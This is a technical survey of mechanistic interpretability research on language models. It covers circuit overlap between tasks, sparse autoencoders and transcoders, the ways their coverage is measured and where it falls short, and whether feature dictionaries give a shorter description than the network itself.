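Merullo and colleagues use the greater-than task to show that tasks don't automatically overlap this much. Its prompt says that a war lasted from 1732 to 17__, and the model has to complete the year with a number above 32. In the smallest GPT-2, they report essentially no overlap between the circuit for this task and the name circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, they found 18 components for the greater-than task, three of which also belong to the name circuit and four to the Colored Objects circuit.

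However, nine of those 18 components are MLPs, which could not count as shared because the other two circuits contain only heads. Comparing only heads gives a larger overlap. The table also includes a task in which the model names a country's capital.

| Task in GPT-2 Medium | Heads in its circuit | Also in the name circuit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 28 | 25 | 2.1 |
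| Greater-than | 9 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Capital cities | 7 | 4 | 0.5 |

The three heads shared with the greater-than task are induction heads, which find repetitions, and the four shared with the capitals task are mover heads, which copy words. Both operations are useful in many tasks, so this overlap is unsurprising. It suggests that some of the 25 heads shared with Colored Objects are shared because they are useful in many tasks, though 25 of 28 is still much more than these other tasks share.

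The overlap may also depend on model size. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large, but none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the name-task heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, even though they weren't in the top ten for that task. A larger model may have many heads that can do the same job. Merullo and colleagues compared only the heads' behaviour, so their results don't show whether the heads' weights are similar enough to count as copies.

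### Choices that change the overlap

Most studies measure overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. This number depends on how many parts the researchers include. If each circuit contains a share p of all the parts, chosen at random, the expected overlap is about

p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.5% when each circuit contains 1% of the parts, 5% when it contains 10%, and 100% when it contains everything. Overlap between real circuits may not rise this smoothly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that models use for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. The overlap did not rise steadily as the circuits grew, because the top-ranked neurons were common to all three formats and lower-ranked ones were more specific. The percentage that Merullo and colleagues found also depends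 on their cut-off. They kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, which they judged to be the smallest cut-off that included the important heads for both tasks.

How important a head appears also depends on what replaces its output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero, so they replaced it with an average over sentences with three different names. Every sentence in the name task repeats a name, so an average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The heads that detect repetition would then have looked less important than they are.

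*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the name circuit on other prompt formats. Some prompts had an added sentence, such as "Mary was happy", so that the right name also appeared twice. If the circuit works by eliminating repeated names, it should now have no name left. The smallest GPT-2 still ranked the right name higher about 89% of the time, although its logit difference fell from 3.5 to 2.1. The isolated circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.7. When the right name appeared three times, the logit difference was 3.2 for the circuit and 1.2 for the model.

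This success was an artefact of how researchers isolate a circuit. Their procedure cut the connections that would have let the duplicate-token heads detect the repetition of the right name. The heads could detect only the repetition of the wrong name, so they always steered the circuit away from that name. A circuit can therefore do well on a new kind of prompt without showing how the full model handles that prompt.

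Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for the new prompts. These contained the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 or 20 more. The overlap with the original circuit was 100% for heads, but 92% and 85% for connections. The extra connections, which a comparison of heads alone would have missed, let the model detect that the right name is repeated, and this makes its answer worse.

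Circuits for a task are usually averaged over many prompts, which can also hide differences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task and finds that they cluster by prompt format. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two prompt styles for the same task shared 73% of the heads that the paper associates with the task.

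### Sums in digits and in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared four ways of writing the same sum: in digits, and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

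| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 6.9% |

If two sets of equal size overlap by 14.5%, about a quarter of each set is in the other. By chance it would be 1%. Models with more overlap between digits and English also tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models). The correlation was weaker for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian.

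The neurons also helped predict which individual sums a model would get right. When the neurons for digits contributed little to an answer in words, the answer was almost always wrong. When they contributed a lot, it was more likely to be right, but far from certain. This is better evidence of a shared function than the overlap alone, because the activity of neurons that are equally active on every input would not predict which answers are right. De Varda and colleagues caution that they have shown which neurons the formats share, but not whether the models use the same algorithm for each format.

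*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that models use similar circuits for digits and number words, and largely separate ones for grammar, even when the sentences are as structurally complex as the sums. This need not contradict de Varda and colleagues, since an overlap of a quarter of the neurons is far more than chance would give but still leaves most of each set unshared.

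### Comparisons across many tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons. The selected neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks from the same domain, and by 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

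They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on those in other domains. The pattern held for cut-offs from 0.05% to 5% and for three kinds of replacement. So tasks that seem related to us tend to share these neurons, and the neurons are not simply active on every task.

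Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, got a very different result when they built circuits from larger parts, namely whole heads and MLPs. They traced six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and science questions, in five models. The circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points less than removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One of those heads gave almost eight times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt.

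When Li and Subramani built the circuits from individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did about 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons varied a lot between examples of the same task. Those that appeared in at least half of the examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 89% when the circuits were built from heads and MLPs. Han and colleagues averaged over many examples, which may be why they could find neurons specific to a domain even though the circuit for any single prompt could look quite different.

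The method used to find circuits affected their overlap even more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits whose heads and MLPs overlapped by 23%, less than half the overlap between the circuits one method produced for two different tasks. Overlap figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same method.

Li and Subramani argue that studies like the one by Merullo and colleagues don't separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. They are right that the 78% overlap alone can't settle this. The objection is weaker against the experiment in which Merullo and colleagues tested how the inhibition heads affect the mover heads. Also, most of the parts that Li and Subramani found in every task are MLPs, which Merullo and colleagues left out when they calculated the 78%. But Merullo and colleagues did not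 test whether removing the 25 shared heads would damage unrelated tasks just as much.

### When a shared head does the same job

One way to test for a shared function is to choose heads on one task and remove them on another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using strings of repeated letters in different proportions. They then gave the model reports in plain English and asked whether more of the reports supported one claim than another. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads matter for both tasks, but heads that every task needs would also pass this test. A stricter control would remove heads that are equally important to an unrelated task, as Li and Subramani did.

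Low overlap between tasks doesn't rule out a shared function either. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to reuse words from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of word relation found different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly included a general component that also worked for other relations. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that six instruction-following tasks shared few of their top-ranked heads and neurons, but the division of work between heads and neurons was similar across tasks.

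Conversely, one head can contribute differently to different tasks. For example, induction heads usually help predict the next word, but in the name circuit, later heads use their output to locate the repeated name. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) studied this by giving models prompts with the same facts but different questions. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they edited the activations in an early layer so that the model answered about the second link even though the prompt asked about the first. The same later heads then responded to different facts.

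The effect of one head on another changed too. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how a later head responded to changes in an earlier one, with and without the edit, and used these measurements to predict how the later head would respond to a new change. In Gemma, predictions from the matching condition's measurements had 53.6% less error than predictions from the average of the two conditions. In Qwen, the reduction was only 5.0%, so a single average described both conditions almost as well.

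The weights were the same in both conditions, so each head still applied the same function to its input. A short rule such as "copy the word that receives the most attention" could hold in every task. But a description that predicts what the head will copy must also include how the task affects where the head attends, and that information is largely in the weights of earlier layers.

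## Feature libraries and how much of the computation they reproduce

Heads and neurons are easy to count because the architecture separates them, but many do several unrelated jobs. Researchers have therefore built large libraries of features, each meant to have a single meaning, including libraries with millions of features for commercial language models. Induction heads hold only about 1% of a model's weights, and the circuits for individual tasks are similarly small, but a library of that size might cover much more of the model.

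### Why neurons are a poor unit

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but stores three features, each with one meaning. French text has the direction (1, 0), legal text (0.6, 0.8) and computer code (−0.6, 0.8). Neither neuron has a single meaning, because the first becomes more active for both French and legal text, and the second responds equally to legal text and code.

If all three features could be active at any strength, we couldn't work out their strengths from two neurons. But if only one feature is active at a time, we can tell from the two activations which one it is and how strong it is. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. Recovering the features still depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one token.

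### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without being told what they mean. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a standard design with two steps:

Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the layer's activations for one token, and z lists how active each feature is. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant b. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

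loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features, and λ sets its strength.

In the two-neuron example, suppose a passage contains legal text at strength 2 and French at strength 0.5, and the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of the activations and its direction. The activations are 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1.7, 1.6), so French scores 1.7, legal text 2.3 and code 0.26. If the autoencoder keeps only the highest score, it reconstructs 2.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.38, 1.84). The squared error is 0.16, about 3% of the squared length of the original. By this measure the reconstruction is about 97% accurate, but it no longer shows that the passage is partly French.

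The penalty also makes the features that remain active systematically too weak. With λ = 0.1, lowering the legal feature from 2.3 to 2.25 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training pushes the value down. Gao and colleagues avoid this by removing the penalty and keeping only the k highest scores for each token, which also lets them choose the number of active features directly.

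Many features in a large dictionary die during training, meaning that they stop activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% could die without countermeasures. They report that only 12 million of the 34 million features were still alive in the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 7% are dead in their own largest dictionary, which has 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. They achieved this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training the dead features to model the error left by the live ones.

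### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes activations that the network has already computed. It can show that a layer contains a feature for legal text without showing how the earlier weights detected that text. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP, a block of neurons in the network, and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its features can therefore substitute for the MLP.

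Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, then the features at that layer and the predicted MLP output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations.

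Replacing every MLP's output with these predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads unchanged. Each layer receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it, and the transcoders were not trained on such activations, so errors can build up.

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed as a fixed error term, and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original model. The error terms guarantee that the result matches the original model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are good.

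The benefit is that features now affect each other additively. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight from s to t. Researchers can draw these contributions as a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the model's answer. In one example, the model has to complete the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to "DAG". The graph also includes the error terms, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show what causes them.

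Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Why measures of coverage disagree

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

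Another measure puts the reconstruction back into the model and checks how well it predicts text. If L is the model's loss, then

loss recovered = (L with the layer set to zero − L with the reconstruction) / (L with the layer set to zero − L of the original)

Researchers can also ask how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the reconstruction, or how often a replacement model gives the same answer as the original. The results look very different:

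| Model and library | What the features replace | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 16 million features | Activations at one layer | Loss recovered | 98.2% |
| GPT-4, 16 million features | Activations at one layer | Training compute for equal loss | 10% of GPT-4's |
| 18-layer model, 10 million features | Every MLP | Reconstruction error | about 11.5% |
| 18-layer model, 10 million features | Every MLP | Same next token as the original | 50% of selected prompts |
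| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | Every MLP | Reconstruction error | 21.7% |

The two GPT-4 results come from the same dictionary and the same loss, but the same gap can look tiny as a percentage of loss recovered and large when converted to training compute. Setting the activations to zero at a late layer removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text, so the loss becomes enormous and even a crude reconstruction reverses most of the increase. Suppose, for illustration, that zeroing the layer raises the loss by 10 nats and that a tenfold increase in training compute lowers it by about 0.18 nats. Recovering 98.2% would then leave the loss 0.18 nats too high, which is about the loss of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

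Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute, which is more informative because it has a meaningful baseline. But a model with a tenth of the compute still predicts most ordinary text well, and the improvement from the remaining compute may consist of many rarely used facts and skills, so the comparison doesn't mean that the dictionary explains 10% of GPT-4.

Variance explained can disagree with both because it weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, and later layers may depend on a direction with little variation. In the two-neuron example, a 3% error would be serious if the next layer had to choose between French and English words. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a dispute about how harmful such errors are. Wes Gurnee found that autoencoder errors raised the loss more than random changes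 of the same size. Later work found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another, so a realistic change of that size may do about as much damage as an autoencoder error.

The 50% agreement comes from a stricter test, which replaces all the MLPs together. If each of the 17 MLPs in the 18-layer model had a 96% chance of preserving the answer, independently of the others, all 17 together would preserve it only half the time. The prompts were also harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text is therefore probably higher.

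Errors also build up inside the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and words rather than error terms, and how much of the influence on the answer they can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. In one example, the first score was 0.80 and the second was 0.61. We would expect this if a fifth of the influence is lost at each step, since 64% remains after two steps and 51% after three. With ordinary transcoders, which each write to only one layer, the first score was 0.78 but the second was only 0.37. Graphs built with ordinary transcoders tend to have longer paths, so influence is lost at more steps.

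The coverage c in the formula for relative length is a share of the bits needed to store the weights, and none of these percentages measures that. The GPT-4 dictionary replaces no weights, since the model still has to compute the activations and use them. The transcoders replace the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, but not the attention layers.

As a result, the graphs don't show how induction heads work. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods explained this case better. They found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. That graph shows that the model answered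 "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

### One feature for many inputs

Addition is a good place to check whether features serve many inputs, because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found features that respond to one of the numbers, features that act like entries in a lookup table, and features for properties of the answer. One lookup feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. For 36 + 59, this gives the last digit, while less precise features give the answer's approximate size. From example texts alone, the researchers had mistaken one lookup feature for a detector of sums ending in 5, but they could label it correctly once they saw which of the 10,000 sums activated it.

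This is far more compact than memorising every sum, because there are only 100 pairs of last digits and each pair occurs in 100 of the 10,000 sums. But the model combines many partial rules instead of following the short procedure taught in schools, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition. Some of them may be artefacts of how the transcoder divides up the computation, so the model's own method might have a shorter description.

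Some features also seem to serve several languages. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives two examples from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. One late-layer feature promotes "your" in English along with words for "your" or "you" in Lithuanian, Thai and Korean. Another promotes "positive" and its Spanish forms. Ameisen and colleagues report that a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found multilingual mechanisms and tested them by intervention.

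The Gemma examples come from the feature's weights, so they show which words the feature promotes but not which languages activate it. They could also arise simply because the model stores translations of a word in similar directions, so that a feature that promotes one translation promotes the others too.

There is some evidence against complete sharing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained simple classifiers on feature activations from Gemma-2-9B. One was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences using eight features, including one that an AI model described as detecting mentions of living rooms. The classifier did poorly when the researchers changed the language. It improved a little when they removed all but the most relevant of the features, so some of the others had probably picked up patterns specific to the English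 examples.

### What the dictionaries leave out

If a dictionary missed features only because it was too small, a larger one would eventually capture everything. Gao and colleagues found signs that this won't happen. They fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries, with one term that shrinks as the dictionary grows and one that doesn't. The second term depends only on k, the number of features active per token:

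remaining error = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32, this is about 20% of the variance, and for k = 128 about 18%. These figures are extrapolations, because the formula is a fit to a limited range of dictionaries. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

Engels and colleagues used public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B to test how well a linear map could predict a dictionary's error from the layer's activations x. The best map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. They could predict the squared size of the error even better, usually explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation.

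This would be surprising if the errors were random. A linear map can predict the error if the dictionary mostly leaves out certain directions, because the map can copy the activations along those directions. Weak reconstructions don't seem to explain the result, although those for Gemma were about 10% shorter than the originals. The predicted error had a cosine of about 0.5 with the activations, whereas it would have been near 1 if the reconstructions were just too short.

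Engels and colleagues then measured what remains unexplained after adding this linear prediction to the reconstruction:

nonlinear error = 1 − R²(x, reconstruction + B x)

Here B is the fitted map and R² is the share of the variance in x that the sum explains. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the total error fell as dictionaries grew, but this nonlinear part stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was held fixed. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat.

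The nonlinear part also seems harder to break down into features. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. The features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that the two parts are different in kind.

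The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Features from earlier in the network predicted up to about 10% of the total error.

Larger dictionaries also make their largest errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a large dictionary's error on each token quite well by multiplying a small dictionary's error by a constant. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for malware in a sentence with scrambled capitals and letters, and almost all the graph's nodes for those words are error terms. The model refuses, but readers cannot tell from the graph how the model recognised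 what the user wanted.

A short description of the model also has to include this residual, or its predictions will be worse. Engels and colleagues conclude that researchers may need a different kind of dictionary, perhaps one with a few dense components alongside the sparse features.

### Controls for readable features

Heap and colleagues got plausible feature descriptions even from transformers with random weights. This can happen because each word enters an untrained transformer as its own random vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever the current word is "Sally". The description of that feature would be accurate, but the regularity would come from the text, since the network has learned nothing.

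High scores for readable features and variance explained therefore mean little unless they are clearly higher than the scores for an untrained copy of the same network. Loss recovered is less vulnerable because an untrained model predicts text at about chance level, so there is hardly any performance to recover. The addition features are also stronger evidence, since an untrained network can't add and changing the features changes the answers as expected.

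Good reconstruction does not require meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could list a direction for every possible activation, and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature.

Descriptions can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" scores well on a common test because it correctly predicts activity wherever the feature is active, and the test gives little weight to the many places where it wrongly predicts activity. For a stricter test, they replaced each feature's activations in GPT-2 with those predicted by a short list of word patterns. The predicted activations explained more of the model than pairs of neighbouring words did, and larger dictionaries with fewer active features did better.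 This score measures only what the descriptions capture, so it better reflects how well someone could rebuild the layer from them.

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if features are the units a model uses, a few of them should make good classifiers, especially when training data is scarce. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, and compared classifiers built on features with classifiers built directly on the activations. To make the comparison fair, they tested whether adding feature-based classifiers to the ordinary methods, and choosing the best method on separate validation data, improved results.

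With plenty of data, this person would choose features for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. Features also gave no consistent advantage with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. These results suggest that the dictionary lost information that matters for many concepts people care about. The features could still be meaningful, since a classifier can use this lost information when it is given the activations.

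### Splitting, absorption and merging

A dictionary can divide a concept more finely than we would like, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They expected to find a feature for saying "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a library can grow by millions of entries without covering many new concepts. Researchers often group related features by hand to get a readable graph, which takes work and probably loses information.

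In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where the general one should be active. For example, a dictionary may have a feature for cities in the United States that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose that a mention of New York should activate a general feature and a specific one, each with strength 1, and that their directions are perpendicular. The penalty is then proportional to 2. If the specific feature also points partly in the general direction, it can represent both at once with strength 1.41. This lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction, so training favours leaving the general feature inactive for New York. An accurate description of the general feature then needs a list of exceptions, even if the network treats every American city alike.

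Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but dictionaries with too few features merge features that tend to occur together, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. In one example, a parent feature occurs alone 30% of the time and together with a child feature 10% of the time, and the dictionary has room for only one direction. If it uses the parent's direction, it misses the child in that 10%, and the average squared error is 0.10. Turning the direction about 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to about 0.07, so training produces a mixture even though the parent's own direction was available. If two features tend to exclude each other, the learned direction includes a negative amount of the feature that the dictionary has no room for.

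To measure merging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If the old features had been mixtures, they should change along the directions of the new features as those come to represent part of what the old ones did. The old features changed this way in every dictionary, even at 65,536 features, but especially in those with 4,096 or fewer. One dictionary design reduces absorption by making the first few features reconstruct the activations on their own, but those features then merge more, as they would in a small dictionary.

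### How many features should be active

The number of features an autoencoder can use at once matters as much as the size of its dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. An autoencoder allowed to use 11 at a time learned the right features, while one allowed only 5 learned mixtures of them. This happens for much the same reason as in a dictionary that is too small, because a mixed direction can partly represent a feature that the limit leaves out.

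Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a dictionary with exactly the right features and limited it to using 5 features at a time. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the dictionary of mixtures, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would choose the wrong one. They prove that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the right features even if it starts with them. A limit that is too high also causes mixing, but many features were still correct in the artificial data.

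In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, dictionaries with about 200 active features gave the best classifiers, while many public dictionaries have fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that the same limit could be too low for some features and too high for others, so real models may not have one correct number of active features. But their result still weakens the case for ranking dictionaries by variance explained. It may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, though nobody has measured how much.

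### What a feature does according to its weights

Most descriptions of features come from the texts that activate them. Liu and Deng argue that this shows when a feature is active but not what it does next, and they use the weights to find out. They multiply a feature's encoder direction by the vector for each input token, which shows which tokens should activate it. They multiply its decoder direction by the vector the model uses to score each output token, which shows which tokens it promotes:

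input score = encoder direction · token's input vector

output score = decoder direction · token's output vector

Liu and Deng count a feature as having a clear token meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens stand out from the rest. By output score, about 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B pass, averaged over layers. These shares depend on thresholds set using the median feature of one layer, so the other three quarters may still have meaning. The pattern across layers is more reliable. In Gemma, the share is high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, early features mostly respond to input tokens and late ones mostly promote output tokens.

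Liu and Deng tested whether the weights predict real effects by removing features while the model was running. They compared each feature that passed with one that failed but was active at the same position. Removing the feature that passed changed the score of its predicted token more in 88–100% of the pairs. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the other feature.

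Other features help determine where the next layer's attention heads attend. When Liu and Deng removed features they had identified from the weights as having this role, the typical effect on attention was at least nine times as large as when they removed comparable features. A feature can have this role without being linked to any recognisable word, so descriptions based on words would miss it. The graphs made by Ameisen and colleagues would also miss it, because they treat attention as fixed.

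Ameisen and colleagues also used the weights between transcoder features to look for mechanisms that hold for every prompt. This worked well for addition, where the lookup feature for 6 and 9 connects to the features for sums ending in 5. But for most other features, the connections were hard to interpret. Overlapping directions create weights between unrelated features, and the method leaves out connections that run through attention.

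Even when a feature's weights are clear, they belong to the transcoder, which may compute the same output differently from the original MLP. For example, ordinary transcoders represent a question about Copenhagen as a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the cross-layer version collapses them into features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but if the model strengthens the signal step by step, it describes a different mechanism from the model's.

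To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activations in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were no better, and possibly slightly worse, at predicting the direction of these effects.

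## Whether the parts list is shorter than the network

A library of features can reproduce much of what a language model computes and still be longer than the model itself. A fair comparison has to count the library, the record of which features each input uses, and the residual that the features miss. The libraries that researchers usually train, called dictionaries, contain more numbers than the network has weights, even before the record and the residual are added.

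### The size of a library for GPT-2

GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights. It has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 activations. Suppose we train a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer. Every feature needs 768 encoder weights to detect it and 768 decoder weights to write it back, which gives

one layer: 2 × 768 × 24,576 ≈ 38 million weights

12 layers: ≈ 453 million weights

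This library is about 3.7 times as large as the network. Turning feature strengths back into activations requires only the decoders, but they alone have 226 million weights. The library also doesn't replace any of the network's weights, so we would still need all of them to work out what the network does with a new text.

Transcoders do better in this respect, since they replace the MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, the same as a transcoder feature. A transcoder with 24,576 features is therefore eight times as large as the MLP it replaces. It would be smaller only if it had fewer features than the MLP has neurons, but researchers use transcoders because they expect the MLP to hold more features than neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature has a separate decoder for its own layer and every later one. Twelve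 layers need 78 decoders, so the library has 1.7 billion weights, almost 14 times as many as the network.

These counts include every feature in full, at the same precision as the network's weights. Coarser rounding would shorten the library, as would describing related features together, such as rotated curve detectors. But these changes would have to shrink the autoencoder library by almost three quarters just to match the size of GPT-2 Small.

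### What a dictionary does shorten

Dictionaries give a much shorter account of a single input. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, lists the active features and their strengths. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the list takes at most about

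bits per token = L₀ (B + log₂ D)

because it takes log₂ D bits to name one feature out of D. A public dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. At 7 bits per strength, the list takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

A sparser dictionary isn't always better. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this takes 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for the feature's strength by the 1,999 bits for its name. Their formula adds these numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary dictionary still gives the shortest description of the three.

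The decoder for this layer has 19.2 million weights. If each takes 7 bits, the dictionary has to describe the activations for about 34,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella, before it saves more bits than its decoder takes up. A dictionary can therefore be useful for describing activations even though it is a poor description of the network. Every new text produces new activations, so we can spread the decoder's bits over as many tokens as we like, whereas we only have to describe the network's weights once.

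The 1,405 bits also leave out the dictionary's reconstruction errors. This dictionary explains 93% of the variance, so a typical error is about a quarter as large as a typical activation. As a rough estimate, suppose the errors are equally large in all 768 activations. At the same precision, each error then takes about 1.9 fewer bits to send than the activation itself, and all 768 take about 3,900 bits. Adding the 1,405 bits for the features gives about 5,300, almost as many as for the raw activations. The dictionary therefore makes the description much shorter only if we can ignore most of the unexplained 7% of the variance.

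The comparison also assumes that the friend doesn't have GPT-2. Someone who has the network can compute every activation from the text, which takes less than 16 bits per token. The list of features is useful because people can read it, but for someone who has the network, the text is a shorter description of the activations.

### Choosing a dictionary by description length

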